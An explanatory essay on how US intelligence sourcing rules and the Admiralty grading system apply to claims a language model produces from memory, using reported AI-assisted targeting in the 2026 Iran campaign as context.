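# Describing source reliability when a language model answers from memory

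## Source descriptions and answers from a model's memory

A source description is a short statement in an intelligence report of where a claim came from and what might make it more or less reliable, such as an informant having heard it second-hand or the photograph behind it being four years old. Analysts have long written such statements about human agents, intercepted messages, satellite images and newspapers. They now also use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some claims in these models' answers cannot be traced to any document. An analyst who repeats such a claim must still describe its source, but the model has no record of where the claim came from.

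### Why intelligence reports describe their sources

The reader of an intelligence report usually cannot observe firsthand what it describes. In *AI and expertise*, an article on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe places they cannot reach and interpret what it finds. For example, the service might recruit someone who sits in on another government's deliberations, or photograph an enemy's missile site from orbit. The minister or military planner then receives a sentence about what the service found and has to decide how much to rely on it.

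Readers can judge little about a report's reliability from its wording alone. Suppose they receive a report that a brigade will move north on Friday. It might come from an officer on the brigade's staff whose last six reports proved right, from a taxi driver who overheard two soldiers, or from a radio message that the enemy wanted someone to intercept. The wording could be identical in all three cases, but the sensible response would be quite different. A description of the source also lets readers notice when two reports that agree both come from the same taxi driver.

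*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe what affects the quality and credibility of their sources, including access, motive, age and possible deception. Analysts must also distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments, and explain how a judgment would be affected if an assumption behind it proved wrong. Both requirements assume that the analyst knows where each statement came from.

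### Weights, memory and retrieval

A language model is a program that calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in a text. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation uses a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To train the model, developers run a vast quantity of text through it, including web pages, books and computer code, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next in each passage. After training, the developers keep the weights but do not include the text with the model, so the model has no stored collection of documents to search.

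A language model can correctly complete "The capital of Mongolia is" without consulting a document because training on many passages that name Ulaanbaatar has made that continuation very probable. Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights, with no document supplied at the time of the question. A person who remembers a fact can sometimes also remember the book or colleague it came from, but a model's weights contain no index linking a statement to the passages behind it.

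With retrieval, other software searches a document store or the web before the model answers, and places what it finds in the model's input next to the question. This is useful to an intelligence service because the model can then work with yesterday's reporting, or with classified cables that no commercial developer had, and because the search leaves a list of documents that a person can open and read. But the model still uses its parametric memory. It processes the retrieved passages with the same weights, and where the passages lack information, it can still fill the gap with something plausible from those weights.

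### Three kinds of claim in one answer

Suppose an analyst gives a model a port authority's log and asks about a freighter. The model answers, "The freighter left on 3 May with eleven containers. Its owner has carried cargo for the navy before. The containers therefore probably hold military equipment."

The date and the number of containers are claims from context because they come from the log, where the analyst can check them. The log does not mention the owner's history, so that sentence is a claim from memory. The remark about military equipment is an inference that combines both kinds of claim, and it fails if the claim about the owner is false. All the sentences have the same tone and confidence, so a reader who finds that the date matches the log may well trust the claim about the owner's history too.

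An analyst with one short log can sort the sentences by hand, since anything missing from the log must have come from somewhere else. This becomes laborious when the search has returned forty documents, and impossible when the fact about the owner also appears in one of them, because the model could then have produced the sentence from the document, from its weights or from both. Having the model label its own sentences does not help much, because it produces the labels by the same next-word calculation as the sentences, and somebody would have to check them too.

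*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes an experiment at Tampere University in Finland that illustrates the difference between answering from memory and summarising a supplied text. Johansson and Riihonen questioned Microsoft Copilot about how armed forces might use language models, to draw out what they called "its own knowledge". Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model with training data up to October 2023. The researchers asked, among other things, which military documents would benefit from a summary. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list had grown to include after-action reviews, field exercises and virtual-reality simulations, for no reason they could identify. Copilot did well when they gave it texts to summarise, including a handbook and a mission report, and preserved the essential points through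 several changes of length and format.

Johansson and Riihonen judged the output by reading it and did not score it, so their work illustrates the contrast without measuring it. Copilot's answers included a statement that it had some familiarity with military documents and a suggestion that its training data included publicly available ones. This may be true, but it is another claim from memory, it identifies no document, and a reader cannot test it.

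Measurements from intelligence work are scarce. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of language models and related systems in open-source intelligence, which uses publicly or commercially available information, and in neighbouring fields. More than twenty of the studies name hallucination, the fluent production of false statements, as a concern. Only one measured how often it happened in a complete open-source intelligence system, finding a rate of 4 per cent under conditions that the reviewers call favourable and non-reproducible. That system used retrieval, so the figure does not show how often claims from memory are false. The reviewers also found that researchers had paid far more attention to collecting and analysing material than to verifying and reporting it, the stages at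 which an analyst has to describe sources.

The difficulty is greatest when a claim from memory stands alone. In a fictional case, an analyst asks a model about a walled compound, and the model answers, without naming a document, that it is a logistics headquarters. That claim may still enter a target file, which officers consult when they decide whether to strike a site.

### Language models in intelligence production and targeting

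How far such a line could spread depends on where intelligence services and armed forces use these models. U.S. officials have confirmed a good deal about the scale of this use but rather little about how it works.

According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April that the agency had used AI to create an intelligence report with no human involvement, and he expected "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays reporting by Politico, adds that the assistants are to help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends, while people still make the important decisions. Neither account names the model or explains how the report dealt with its sources. An assistant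 that verifies findings using the same weights that produced the draft, instead of going back to the documents, provides hardly any real check.

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now also goes by Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each for access to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has stated that the department and other national security agencies use its models for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other things. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April that the department itself had not publicly described the full range of uses.

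The fullest official account is *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, gave to a House subcommittee in May. By then, GenAI.mil, the department's platform for the most advanced commercial models, had over 1.2 million users, and the department had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents through it. Some of these agents answer questions about the US Code or the law of armed conflict, and Stanley presents them as replacements for "static manuals". Manuals have titles, editions and page numbers that a reader can cite. Stanley does not explain whether the agents look up their answers in the manuals or produce part of them from memory, which anyone citing an answer needs to know.

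Stanley also credits the Maven Smart System, a platform on which the military assembles intelligence and plans strikes, with a central part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. In his account, Maven and a companion data platform enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Maven has over 50,000 users. Stanley does not mention a language model inside Maven in his testimony. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command responsible for the campaign, confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" in remarks that DefenseScoop reported and insisted that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but he did not identify a system either. The closest thing to an on-record link between Maven and a language model comes from Colonel Arlon Smith, who told Janes on 20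 March that the Marines would not use Claude within Maven because the department had issued guidance against it, as Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. It can be inferred from his words that Claude had probably been available in Maven at some point.

The remaining claims rest on unnamed sources and journalists' own reporting. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (A News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report in which two people familiar with the process describe Maven, with Claude built in, generating hundreds of possible targets, supplying their coordinates and ranking them by importance. Anthropic and Palantir, which developed Maven, declined to comment. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, which "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify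 points of interest. The two newspapers may only be defining "target" and "point of interest" differently, but the difference matters to anyone asking who or what first classified a building as military. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also describes an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target.

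None of these accounts describes a model answering from memory. Manson counts more than 179 data feeds running into Maven, so much of a model's output there presumably comes from context, and outsiders cannot know how much does not. Changing suppliers would not settle the matter, because the replacement language models also have parametric memory. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the company's limits on military use, and in September a federal appeals court left the department free to keep removing them. By then the department had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, the Congressional Research Service reports.

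One strike in the Iran campaign shows how serious the consequences can be when a record misstates what a building is. On 28 February missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed 123 children, according to Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon inquiry, which Hindustan Times relays in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon has not released the full inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express article based on the same Bloomberg report, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily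 on Palantir's Maven software and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The public reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school, and it does not attribute the false label to a language model.

Investigators could reconstruct how the false label had survived because they had a database entry, imagery that contradicted it, and an analyst's note in the wrong system. If the same label had come from a model's weights, they would have had only a sentence, with no source record to open, date or compare. An analyst who puts such a sentence into a file faces this problem earlier, when filling in the form's source field, and has to work out what they can truthfully write about the source of a claim that the model cannot trace.

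## What the US sourcing rules ask for, item by item

Two directives govern what an American analyst writes in that field. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, sets nine tradecraft standards. The first requires analysts to describe their sources, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) applies it to their methods as well. ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, specifies what goes into an endnote, what a source description can cover and how long an agency must keep a record.

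US agencies adopted common standards after the September 11 attacks and the flawed assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, according to *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. ODNI explains that the 2004 intelligence reform law required agencies to review their finished analysis and gave analysts an ombudsman to approach about bias or political pressure. It issued the first versions of both directives in 2007 and the current ones in January 2015.

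Both directives are still in force. ODNI has amended Directive 203 twice, once to change the ombudsman's position and once to require annual training in the standards, but neither amendment changed the rules on sources. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no replacement for either directive. ODNI still listed both, under a notice that all such policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The notice doesn't say when the review will end or what might change. The Cipher Brief argues for modernising the standards because they were designed for scarce, secret information and long written reports.

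### What counts as a source

Directive 206 defines a source as an originator or a "discrete parcel of data or information" that contributes to the basis of an analysis or affects it. ODNI's examples include a person, a book, a quotation, a database record and a tweet. The model's sentence about the walled compound is a source by that definition, because it is a discrete piece of text and the analyst is about to rely on it. Any training documents that contributed to the sentence are also sources, but the analyst cannot name them.

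A report needs an endnote, which the directive calls a source reference citation, whenever its text names a source or a judgment depends on one. Suppose the analyst writes that a strike on the compound would delay supplies to the northern front. That judgment depends on the compound being a logistics headquarters, so it needs an endnote even if the report never mentions a language model.

Directive 206 also has a looser kind of reference, the appended reference citation, for background and further reading. It requires much less detail, but ODNI reserves it for information that does not support any specific part of the analysis. An analyst could use it for a conversation in which the model suggested place names to look up and the analyst then found and cited proper documents, but not for the claim on which the judgment about supplies depends.

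The directive applies only to types of product that agencies have nominated for a central list, and only when agencies send those products to outside readers. Databases and graphics can qualify as well as written assessments. Whether the rules cover a target file therefore depends on which organisation compiled it and whether the list includes files of that type. Analysts need to cite their own exchanges with a model only when something from them enters a listed product.

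### The endnote and the "most original source"

An endnote must identify the originator, author, producer or owner of the material and give its title, its date and an identifier exact enough for a reader to find and retrieve it. It also includes a page number where there is one, several classification markings, and a source descriptor if the main text doesn't already contain one.

An analyst could fill in every field of the endnote for the compound. The producer is the company that developed the model, the title is a label for the conversation, the date is today's, and the identifier is the number of the file where the analyst saved the exchange. A reader who follows the endnote will find the same sentence the analyst already reported and learn nothing more about the compound.

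Another provision of Directive 206 is that an endnote should refer to the "most original source" that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. If a newspaper quotes a ministry's press release, for example, the analyst should normally cite the release. The endnote for the compound, which leads back only to the model's answer, seems to fit this wording, because a training document that nobody can identify is not in a form suitable for analysis and the model's answer is then the most original source available. But ODNI also states that sourcing information should help readers judge the quality of the sources and retrieve them, and this endnote hardly does that.

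It is better to look for a document that supports the claim. If the analyst finds a government gazette that lists the compound as a logistics headquarters, they can cite the gazette instead of the model. However, the gazette does not show where the model got the claim, which matters if the analyst counts the model and the gazette as two sources.

### Descriptors, summaries and records

The source descriptor is the part of the citation that deals with quality. According to ODNI, it may cover accuracy and completeness, possible denial and deception, the age of the information and whether it still holds, the technical side of collection, and the source's access, validation, motivation, possible bias or expertise. The analyst describes these factors in words, rather than with a letter and number as in the Admiralty system, and needs to cover only those that matter to the judgment at hand.

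When citing an intelligence or diplomatic report, an analyst must use the source descriptor from the report and explain any substantial change to it. A model's answer comes with no descriptor. The nearest precedent is publicly available information, for which analysts may generally write their own. Asking the model to write the descriptor would only produce more claims from memory.

The table applies the main items to the claim about the compound.

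| Item | What the analyst can truthfully enter | Does it describe the origin of the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Originator | The model's developer | No. Nobody knows who first called the compound a headquarters. |
| Identifier | The file number of the saved conversation | No. It leads to the answer and not to a document behind it. |
| Title | A label for the conversation | No. The underlying work, if there is one, remains unnamed. |
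| Date | The day the model gave the answer | No. The information may be years older. |
| Access | What the developer has disclosed about the training data | No. It does not show that any writer could observe the compound. |
| Motivation and bias | The wording of the question and any known bias in the model | No. The original writer's motives remain unknown. |
| Currency | The end date of the training data, if the developer gives one | In part. It limits how recent the fact can be, but not how old. |
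| Denial and deception | A general warning that training data may contain falsehoods | No. Nobody can tell whether someone planted this claim. |
| Accuracy and validation | Published test results for the model | No. They do not show that anyone checked this claim. |

ODNI calls for a descriptor whenever the information in a source comes from a significantly different time than the source itself. This is especially important for a model's answer, which is dated today but may contain facts from any year its training data covers. The analyst can warn that the dates probably differ, but can't say by how much. A label that was accurate when written can be false by the time someone acts on it, as may have happened with the school in Minab.

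A description of the source's motivation can mislead in a different way. An analyst could truthfully write that the language model had no personal motive, but this might wrongly reassure the reader. Whoever first wrote that the compound was a logistics headquarters may well have had a motive, particularly if they were at war with its owners.

A source summary statement assesses all the sources behind a product together. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. They should explain which sources matter most to the main judgments and which corroborate or contradict each other. For the compound, the analyst can write that the judgment about supplies rests on one answer from a language model, with no document behind it. If the report also cites a magazine article that calls the compound a headquarters, the analyst should be careful about treating it as corroboration,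 because the article may have been in the model's training data. The two would then be one source, like the two reports from the same taxi driver.

The rule on records is the easiest for a claim from memory to meet. When a source is likely to change or disappear, or when the agency does not store it systematically, the agency must keep a record for at least a year. ODNI mentions internet postings, telephone conversations and transcripts of chat sessions. If a product's judgments hold for a stated period, the agency must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. The rule works just as well for a conversation with a model, though in 2015 the drafters presumably had chats between people in mind. The analyst should save the exact question and answer, because asking again may produce a different answer, as Johansson and Riihonen found with Copilot.

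### Standard 206-01 and the citation of AI tools

Directive 206 instructs agencies to report new types of source that do not fit the ordinary endnote, so that ODNI can consider publishing a standard for them. Standard 206-01 supplements the directive with rules for publicly and commercially available information. Its 2017 version did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research, a website that explains the rules to open-source investigators. ODNI signed a new version on 2 December 2024. Federal News Network reports that it applies to both reporting and analysis, and MeriTalk reports that it covers AI-generated reports, models that sort items into categories, and generative systems.

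Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a summary for practitioners, lists what an analyst has to document about an AI tool: its name, the model's version and relevant parameters, the origin of its training data, and measures of performance such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. Both measures suit a program that finds tanks in satellite photographs, because a tester can count the tanks, but it is much less clear what they would mean for one sentence about one compound.

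*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, an article by the open-source intelligence company Babel Street, quotes the standard's example of a source descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor contains only the name of a fictional platform, TalkXYZ, and the text of the prompt, which is a request for a formal report on Beijing and its history and ends with "Include citations from National Geographic." It omits the model's version and the date, which may belong elsewhere in the full citation.

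The standard's example for a think tank's website, which Babel Street also quotes, is much more informative. It includes the think tank's mission to increase public spending in some area and a warning that its guest authors produce factual, original research but often from the institution's own policy position. The reader learns something about motive, bias and accuracy. The descriptor for the Beijing report covers none of these. It records that someone requested citations from National Geographic, but not whether the platform supplied any, whether the articles exist (models sometimes invent references) or whether they support the report. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the report drew on National Geographic.

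The standard describes the tool but leaves the source of a claim undescribed when a model answers from memory. In many other uses of AI, the analyst can cite the source separately. When a program counts tanks in a photograph, the analyst cites the photograph as the source, and the AI fields describe the method. Directive 203 requires analysts to identify both. Likewise, when a model summarises ten cables, the analyst can cite each cable. When a model answers from memory, the analyst can fill in the same fields about the method but has no photograph or cable to cite.

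Pangea Research defends the standard by treating the tool itself as a source. It compares a model's training data to an informant's access, its accuracy rate to the informant's reliability, and its known biases and failures to the informant's limitations. The fields also have practical benefits. A reader who sees the prompt can spot a leading question, such as "Why did the army choose this compound as its logistics headquarters?" Another analyst who knows the version and settings can put the same question to the same model. A reader who knows that a sentence came from a chatbot can at least be cautious about it.

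These are good reasons to keep the fields, but a description of a model's training data reveals less about access than an informant's job does. If an informant serves on a brigade's staff, the reader knows that this person could have seen the brigade's orders. The reader cannot tell from "public web pages up to October 2023" whether any page in the training data mentioned the compound, let alone whether its author had been near it. The accuracy rate is similarly weak because it averages over test questions that may have had nothing to do with military buildings.

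When a company provides data it did not create, the standard also calls for the citation to explain who created or owns the original, where it is kept and what the company changed, according to Pangea Research. This rule is aimed at firms that collect and resell material such as social media posts and press reports. A language model also reworks other people's text, on a far larger scale, so the same principle ought to apply to it. But for a claim from memory, the analyst could not supply the creator, the location or the changes. Pangea Research advises investigators to describe what they know of a platform's undisclosed sources. For the compound, the analyst would have to write that the original source is unknown, which would be more informative than the version number.

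ODNI may well return to the subject. MeriTalk reports that the standard acknowledges that emerging technologies may not always fit its categories. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's open-source executive, described the standard as "the first of several updates" to guidance. A field where analysts mark claims the tool produced without a document would be a small addition.

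### Directive 505 and the design of AI systems

In January 2025 ODNI also issued Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the AI systems that intelligence agencies develop, buy or use. It requires agencies to design and deploy AI, where relevant, so that their staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. A strict reading would count against any system that mixes claims from memory with claims from retrieved documents without marking which is which, because users who can't distinguish them can't cite them properly.

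Other provisions of Directive 505 are of limited help. Agencies must keep data traceable between a system's inputs and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". A retrieved cable is plainly an input, and software can log it. Training text may not count as an input, and even if it does, very little tracing may be practicable. Agencies must also track "AI provenance", and the directive sets up a central registry of models for this purpose. A registry can show where a model came from, but not the source of its claim about a compound. The directive also requires minimum standards for documenting training data, which must cover at least synthetic data and data that someone has filled in or augmented. This leaves open how much an agency has to know about the ordinary web pages in a commercial model's training data.

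Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agency staff also remain accountable for any analysis they derive from AI. But the notice may cover a whole document, in which case readers still wouldn't know which sentences came from the model's memory.

ODNI exempts AI that anyone can use for free from all but a provision on risk management, provided that staff use it lawfully on the same terms as the public and no agency has modified it. An analyst who asks a free chatbot the question about the compound may therefore have no duty under Directive 505 to tell readers that AI was used. Directives 203 and 206 contain no such exemption, so the analyst still has to describe the answer's source if it appears in a listed product.

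### Issuing first and sourcing within 30 days

Directive 206 also lets an agency issue an urgent product before its sourcing is complete if finishing the sourcing first isn't feasible. The agency must then reissue the product with all appropriate sourcing as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. ODNI's examples are urgent needs in a crisis and time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, which would presumably include much targeting work.

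This is reasonable for ordinary intelligence, because the informant's report or the photograph already exists and the analyst only needs time to write the endnotes. When a claim comes from a model's memory, the analyst may spend the 30 days looking for a document that does not exist. Meanwhile, others can act on the product. At the pace of targeting that Stanley described to Congress, a corrected file could easily arrive after the strike.

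If the analyst has found a supporting document by the deadline, they can cite it. Otherwise they can reissue the product, citing the saved conversation and stating that the claim's origin is unknown, or withdraw the claim and any judgment that depends on it. If they withdraw it, they should tell readers of the first version why the judgment about supplies was removed, because Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how their major judgments differ from those they published earlier.

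The analyst also has little reason to wait 30 days before warning the reader, because they know from the start that they have no document for the claim and can say so in one line. They could word the warning as an assumption, since ODNI's Directive 203 requires analysts to state an assumption explicitly when it fills an important gap in the information. For example, they could write that they are assuming the compound is a logistics headquarters because of an untraced answer from a language model, and that a strike would probably not delay supplies if the assumption is wrong.

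That line should be in the main text, next to the claim. Directive 206 lets agencies change or remove sourcing information when they prepare less classified copies of a product for more readers. If such a copy gives no source for the claim about the compound, a reader may assume that the agency is protecting a secret one.

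## Grading a model's claim for reliability and credibility

The American directives let an analyst describe a source in words, but many military, police and corporate analysts also have to give it a grade. They mostly use the Admiralty system, in which a letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of each piece of information. A grade of B2 means that the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true. Pangea Research traces the system to 1939, when Britain's Director of Naval Intelligence wanted a way to evaluate many reports from ships, agents and allied services without attaching a long caveat to each. NATO later adopted it.

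Suppose the file on the walled compound has a box for this grade. The analyst must then assign a letter and a number to a sentence that a language model produced from memory.

### What each grade presupposes

The tables follow Pangea Research's account of NATO's 2016 doctrine.

| Letter | Label | What the analyst knows about the source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | There is no doubt about its authenticity, trustworthiness or competence, and it has always been reliable. |
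| B | Usually reliable | There are minor doubts, but most of its past information was valid. |
| C | Fairly reliable | There are doubts, but it has provided valid information before. |
| D | Not usually reliable | There are significant doubts, though it has provided some valid information. |
| E | Unreliable | It has a history of providing invalid information. |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | It has no track record. |

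| Number | Label | What the analyst knows about the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | An independent source confirms it, and it is logical and fits what else is known. |
| 2 | Probably true | Nobody has confirmed it, but it is logical and fits other reporting. |
| 3 | Possibly true | Nobody has confirmed it. It is reasonably logical and agrees with some of the other reporting. |
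| 4 | Doubtful | It is possible but not particularly logical, and there is nothing to compare it with. |
| 5 | Improbable | It is not logical, and other reporting contradicts it. |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | There is no basis for an evaluation. |

An analyst can grade a source from A to E only if the source has reported several times and someone has checked the reports. The analyst also needs a reason to expect the record to continue, usually the source's access. An officer on a brigade's staff who was right six times was probably right because he sees the brigade's orders, and he will probably see the next ones too. If he moves to a post in another city, his six correct reports are much weaker evidence that his seventh will be right.

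The credibility number depends on other information about the same subject, and a 1 requires that information to come from an independent source. Some versions of the scale label grade 1 "completely credible", which unfortunately omits the need for an independent source.

Analysts are supposed to decide the letter and the number separately, so both A5 (an improbable claim from a completely reliable source) and E1 (an unreliable source's claim, confirmed by others) are possible grades.

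The boundary between 4 and 6 is less clear. Pangea Research gives a 4 to a tip about crime in a sector where the police have no other coverage, because the tip is possible but they have nothing to check it against. Another analyst could easily give it a 6. The same disagreement would arise over the claim about the compound if the analyst had no other information about the site.

### Whose reliability the letter would describe

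An analyst has to decide what the source is before choosing a letter. For the claim about the compound, the source could be the people who wrote the training documents, the company that developed the model, or the model itself.

The writers are closest to the kind of source the letter was designed to rate. One of them may have watched supply trucks come and go, or copied a rumour from a forum. Nobody can identify them, so their letter is F. There may also be no such writer to rate, because the model may have combined documents about other compounds into a plausible sentence about this one.

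The developer also gets an F on the subject of military sites, because its reputation for good software isn't a record of accurate reports about them. This is so even though it is identifiable, remains in business as its models come and go, and is already named in the endnote as the producer. Pangea Research suggests a B for a media outlet with a strong editorial record and occasional corrections, but a newspaper's editors normally read an article before they print it. Nobody at the developer read the sentence about the compound before the analyst did. The company may also offer several models that differ a good deal in accuracy.

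The model is the only one of the three that an analyst can test repeatedly. This matters because the US Army's old field manual treated reliability as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true, according to Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. By that definition, an analyst can give a model a reliability letter. Grading machines also has a precedent, since Pangea Research would give an A to a technical collection system that performs within its specifications under varying conditions without significant errors.

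A model answering from memory is less like a collection system than it seems. It can't observe a compound the way an overhead camera does, and depends entirely on what people had written by the time of its training.

HMRC's *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)* describes a British scale on which a 2 means that the source knows the information personally, and a 3 means that the source doesn't know it personally but there is corroboration. A language model has no personal knowledge of a compound, so its claim could never get a 2 on this scale. The Admiralty number doesn't make this distinction, so an eyewitness and someone repeating gossip can both get a 2 if what they say is logical and fits other reporting.

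### F6 by default

The simplest policy is to mark every claim from memory as F6. According to Pangea Research, F6 is already the most common grade in open-source work, because much of the material comes from unknown people and analysts can't immediately corroborate it. It makes sense to treat an untraceable sentence from a model like an anonymous post. The grade requires no testing and doesn't exaggerate what anyone knows.

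But the default policy gives very different claims the same grade. Suppose the model's answer includes the claims that the country's defence ministry is in the capital and that the walled compound is a logistics headquarters. Thousands of documents probably support the first claim, while the second may be a guess. Both are graded F6. After seeing several F6 claims about ministries turn out to be right, a reader may start to trust the one about the compound. Pangea Research describes a similar problem on social media, where a long-established account with a verified identity and an anonymous account created that morning both get an F.

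An F grade for a new informant is usually temporary, because after a few reports the analyst can begin to judge the informant's reliability. If the source is the unknown writer behind the model's sentence, asking the model more questions won't help the analyst judge that writer, because the next answer may come from someone else's document.

The analyst can replace the 6 after comparing the claim with other information. A recent photograph might show loading bays and a line of trucks, which would justify F3 or perhaps F2. But the analyst should be stricter than usual about what counts as support. Developers train a model to produce likely text, so even its false statements tend to be logical and to resemble what people have published. A claim can therefore meet much of the description of a 2 just because a model wrote it. A photograph taken last week is better evidence than an old magazine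 article, because the photograph can't have been in the training data.

### A letter based on the model's record

An agency that finds F too uninformative could test the model and give it a letter based on the results. The agency can ask a model a thousand questions in an afternoon, whereas an informant might take years to produce thirty reports. With the letter, readers would also know to trust a model that is nearly always right more than one that is wrong half the time.

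A model is hard to grade because its accuracy varies by subject. Suppose a test has 900 questions about well-known facts, such as capitals and ministries, and 100 about the functions of particular military buildings. The model gets 882 of the first group right and 40 of the second. Its overall score is 92 per cent, which could reasonably earn a B or even an A. But on the military questions, the only ones that resemble the question about the compound, it scored 40 per cent, which looks more like a D.

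Long before language models existed, Samet suggested addressing this problem by rating a frequently used source separately for each category of information it provides. An agency could give the same model a B for government institutions and a D for military buildings. Separate ratings are much better than one letter for everything, and an agency that wants to grade models at all should use them.

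The agency can only mark answers about buildings whose function it already knows, and those are likely to be the buildings people have written about most. The analyst is asking about the compound because little is known about it, so a letter grade from the test would probably be too high for that question, and it's hard to say by how much. The developer may also replace the model with a new version, which would be a new source and start again at F.

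### No grade until someone finds a document

A stricter agency could refuse to grade the model's claim. The analyst would treat the claim as a suggestion of where to look, and would grade only a document found by looking. For example, a government gazette that lists the compound has an identifiable publisher, and the analyst can check whether its earlier listings were accurate. The letter and number would keep their ordinary meaning, and readers would be less likely to mistake the model's confidence for evidence.

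This policy is the most faithful to the scale, and that seems right for a claim that might help justify a strike. But it would also discard information that people could use. Suppose the model had instead answered that part of the compound is now a primary school. The analyst searches for an hour and finds nothing, perhaps because the local authority never put its list of schools online. If the analyst then follows the policy and leaves the claim out of the file, the officers planning the strike may never learn of the possibility. Passing on a wrong warning would take up a few hours of someone's time, which is far less serious than the children's deaths that could follow from withholding a correct one.

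So an agency that withholds the grade should still have a way to pass on the claim, for example as an ungraded lead with a request for new imagery. If a document turns up, the agency should treat it and the model as separate sources. A B2 grade for the gazette gives no reason to trust the model's next claim.

### How people assign and read the grades

All of these policies rely on readers understanding the grade roughly as the analyst meant it. Researchers have tested this several times since the 1960s, and the results are not very encouraging.

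*Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968), which Samet summarises, examined how people graded reports in an Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had both a reliability letter and a credibility number. Among those that did, 87 per cent had a letter and number at the same position on their scales, such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone made up 74 per cent. Some matching is natural because reliable sources tend to provide credible information, but a system with 36 possible grades conveys little if three-quarters of the reports get the same one.

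In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's official answer about 15 per cent of the time for the letter and 49 per cent of the time for the number. A flow diagram that led them through the decision step by step did not help.

Samet then tested how 37 Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course interpreted the grades, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted half of a grade, and they estimated the missing half. If the letter and number were independent, as the Army manual required, knowing one would not help them estimate the other. Only 10 captains answered as if the two were independent. The other 27 expected them to match, so that a source rated C would most likely have provided information rated 3. When Samet asked directly, 24 captains said they could not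 truly make the two judgments independently.

Samet thought the captains' expectation was quite reasonable. If an analyst knows nothing about a report except who sent it, the best estimate of its accuracy is the sender's past accuracy. The argument is fair, but it creates a difficulty for anyone grading a model. An analyst who has only the model's test record might enter B for the record and then 2 because a B source is probably right. The reader would see two ratings and could easily suppose that they rested on two pieces of evidence.

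In another task, the captains predicted which of two camps the enemy would attack. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number, as with A3 against C1. The captains followed the report with the better number in 72 per cent of choices in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. When they estimated probabilities for all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5, a drop of two letters had about the same effect on their estimates as a drop of one number.

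The captains mostly agreed on how to rank the combinations but disagreed widely about what probability each grade meant. For both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true", their estimates ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. On average, they expected a B source to be right 73 per cent of the time and a C source 57 per cent. Pangea Research, by contrast, gives a C to a data vendor with errors in roughly a quarter of cases, which the average captain would have given a B. Samet recommended replacing the two ratings with a single numerical probability that a report is true, though he expected it would be very hard to get analysts to assign accurate probabilities.

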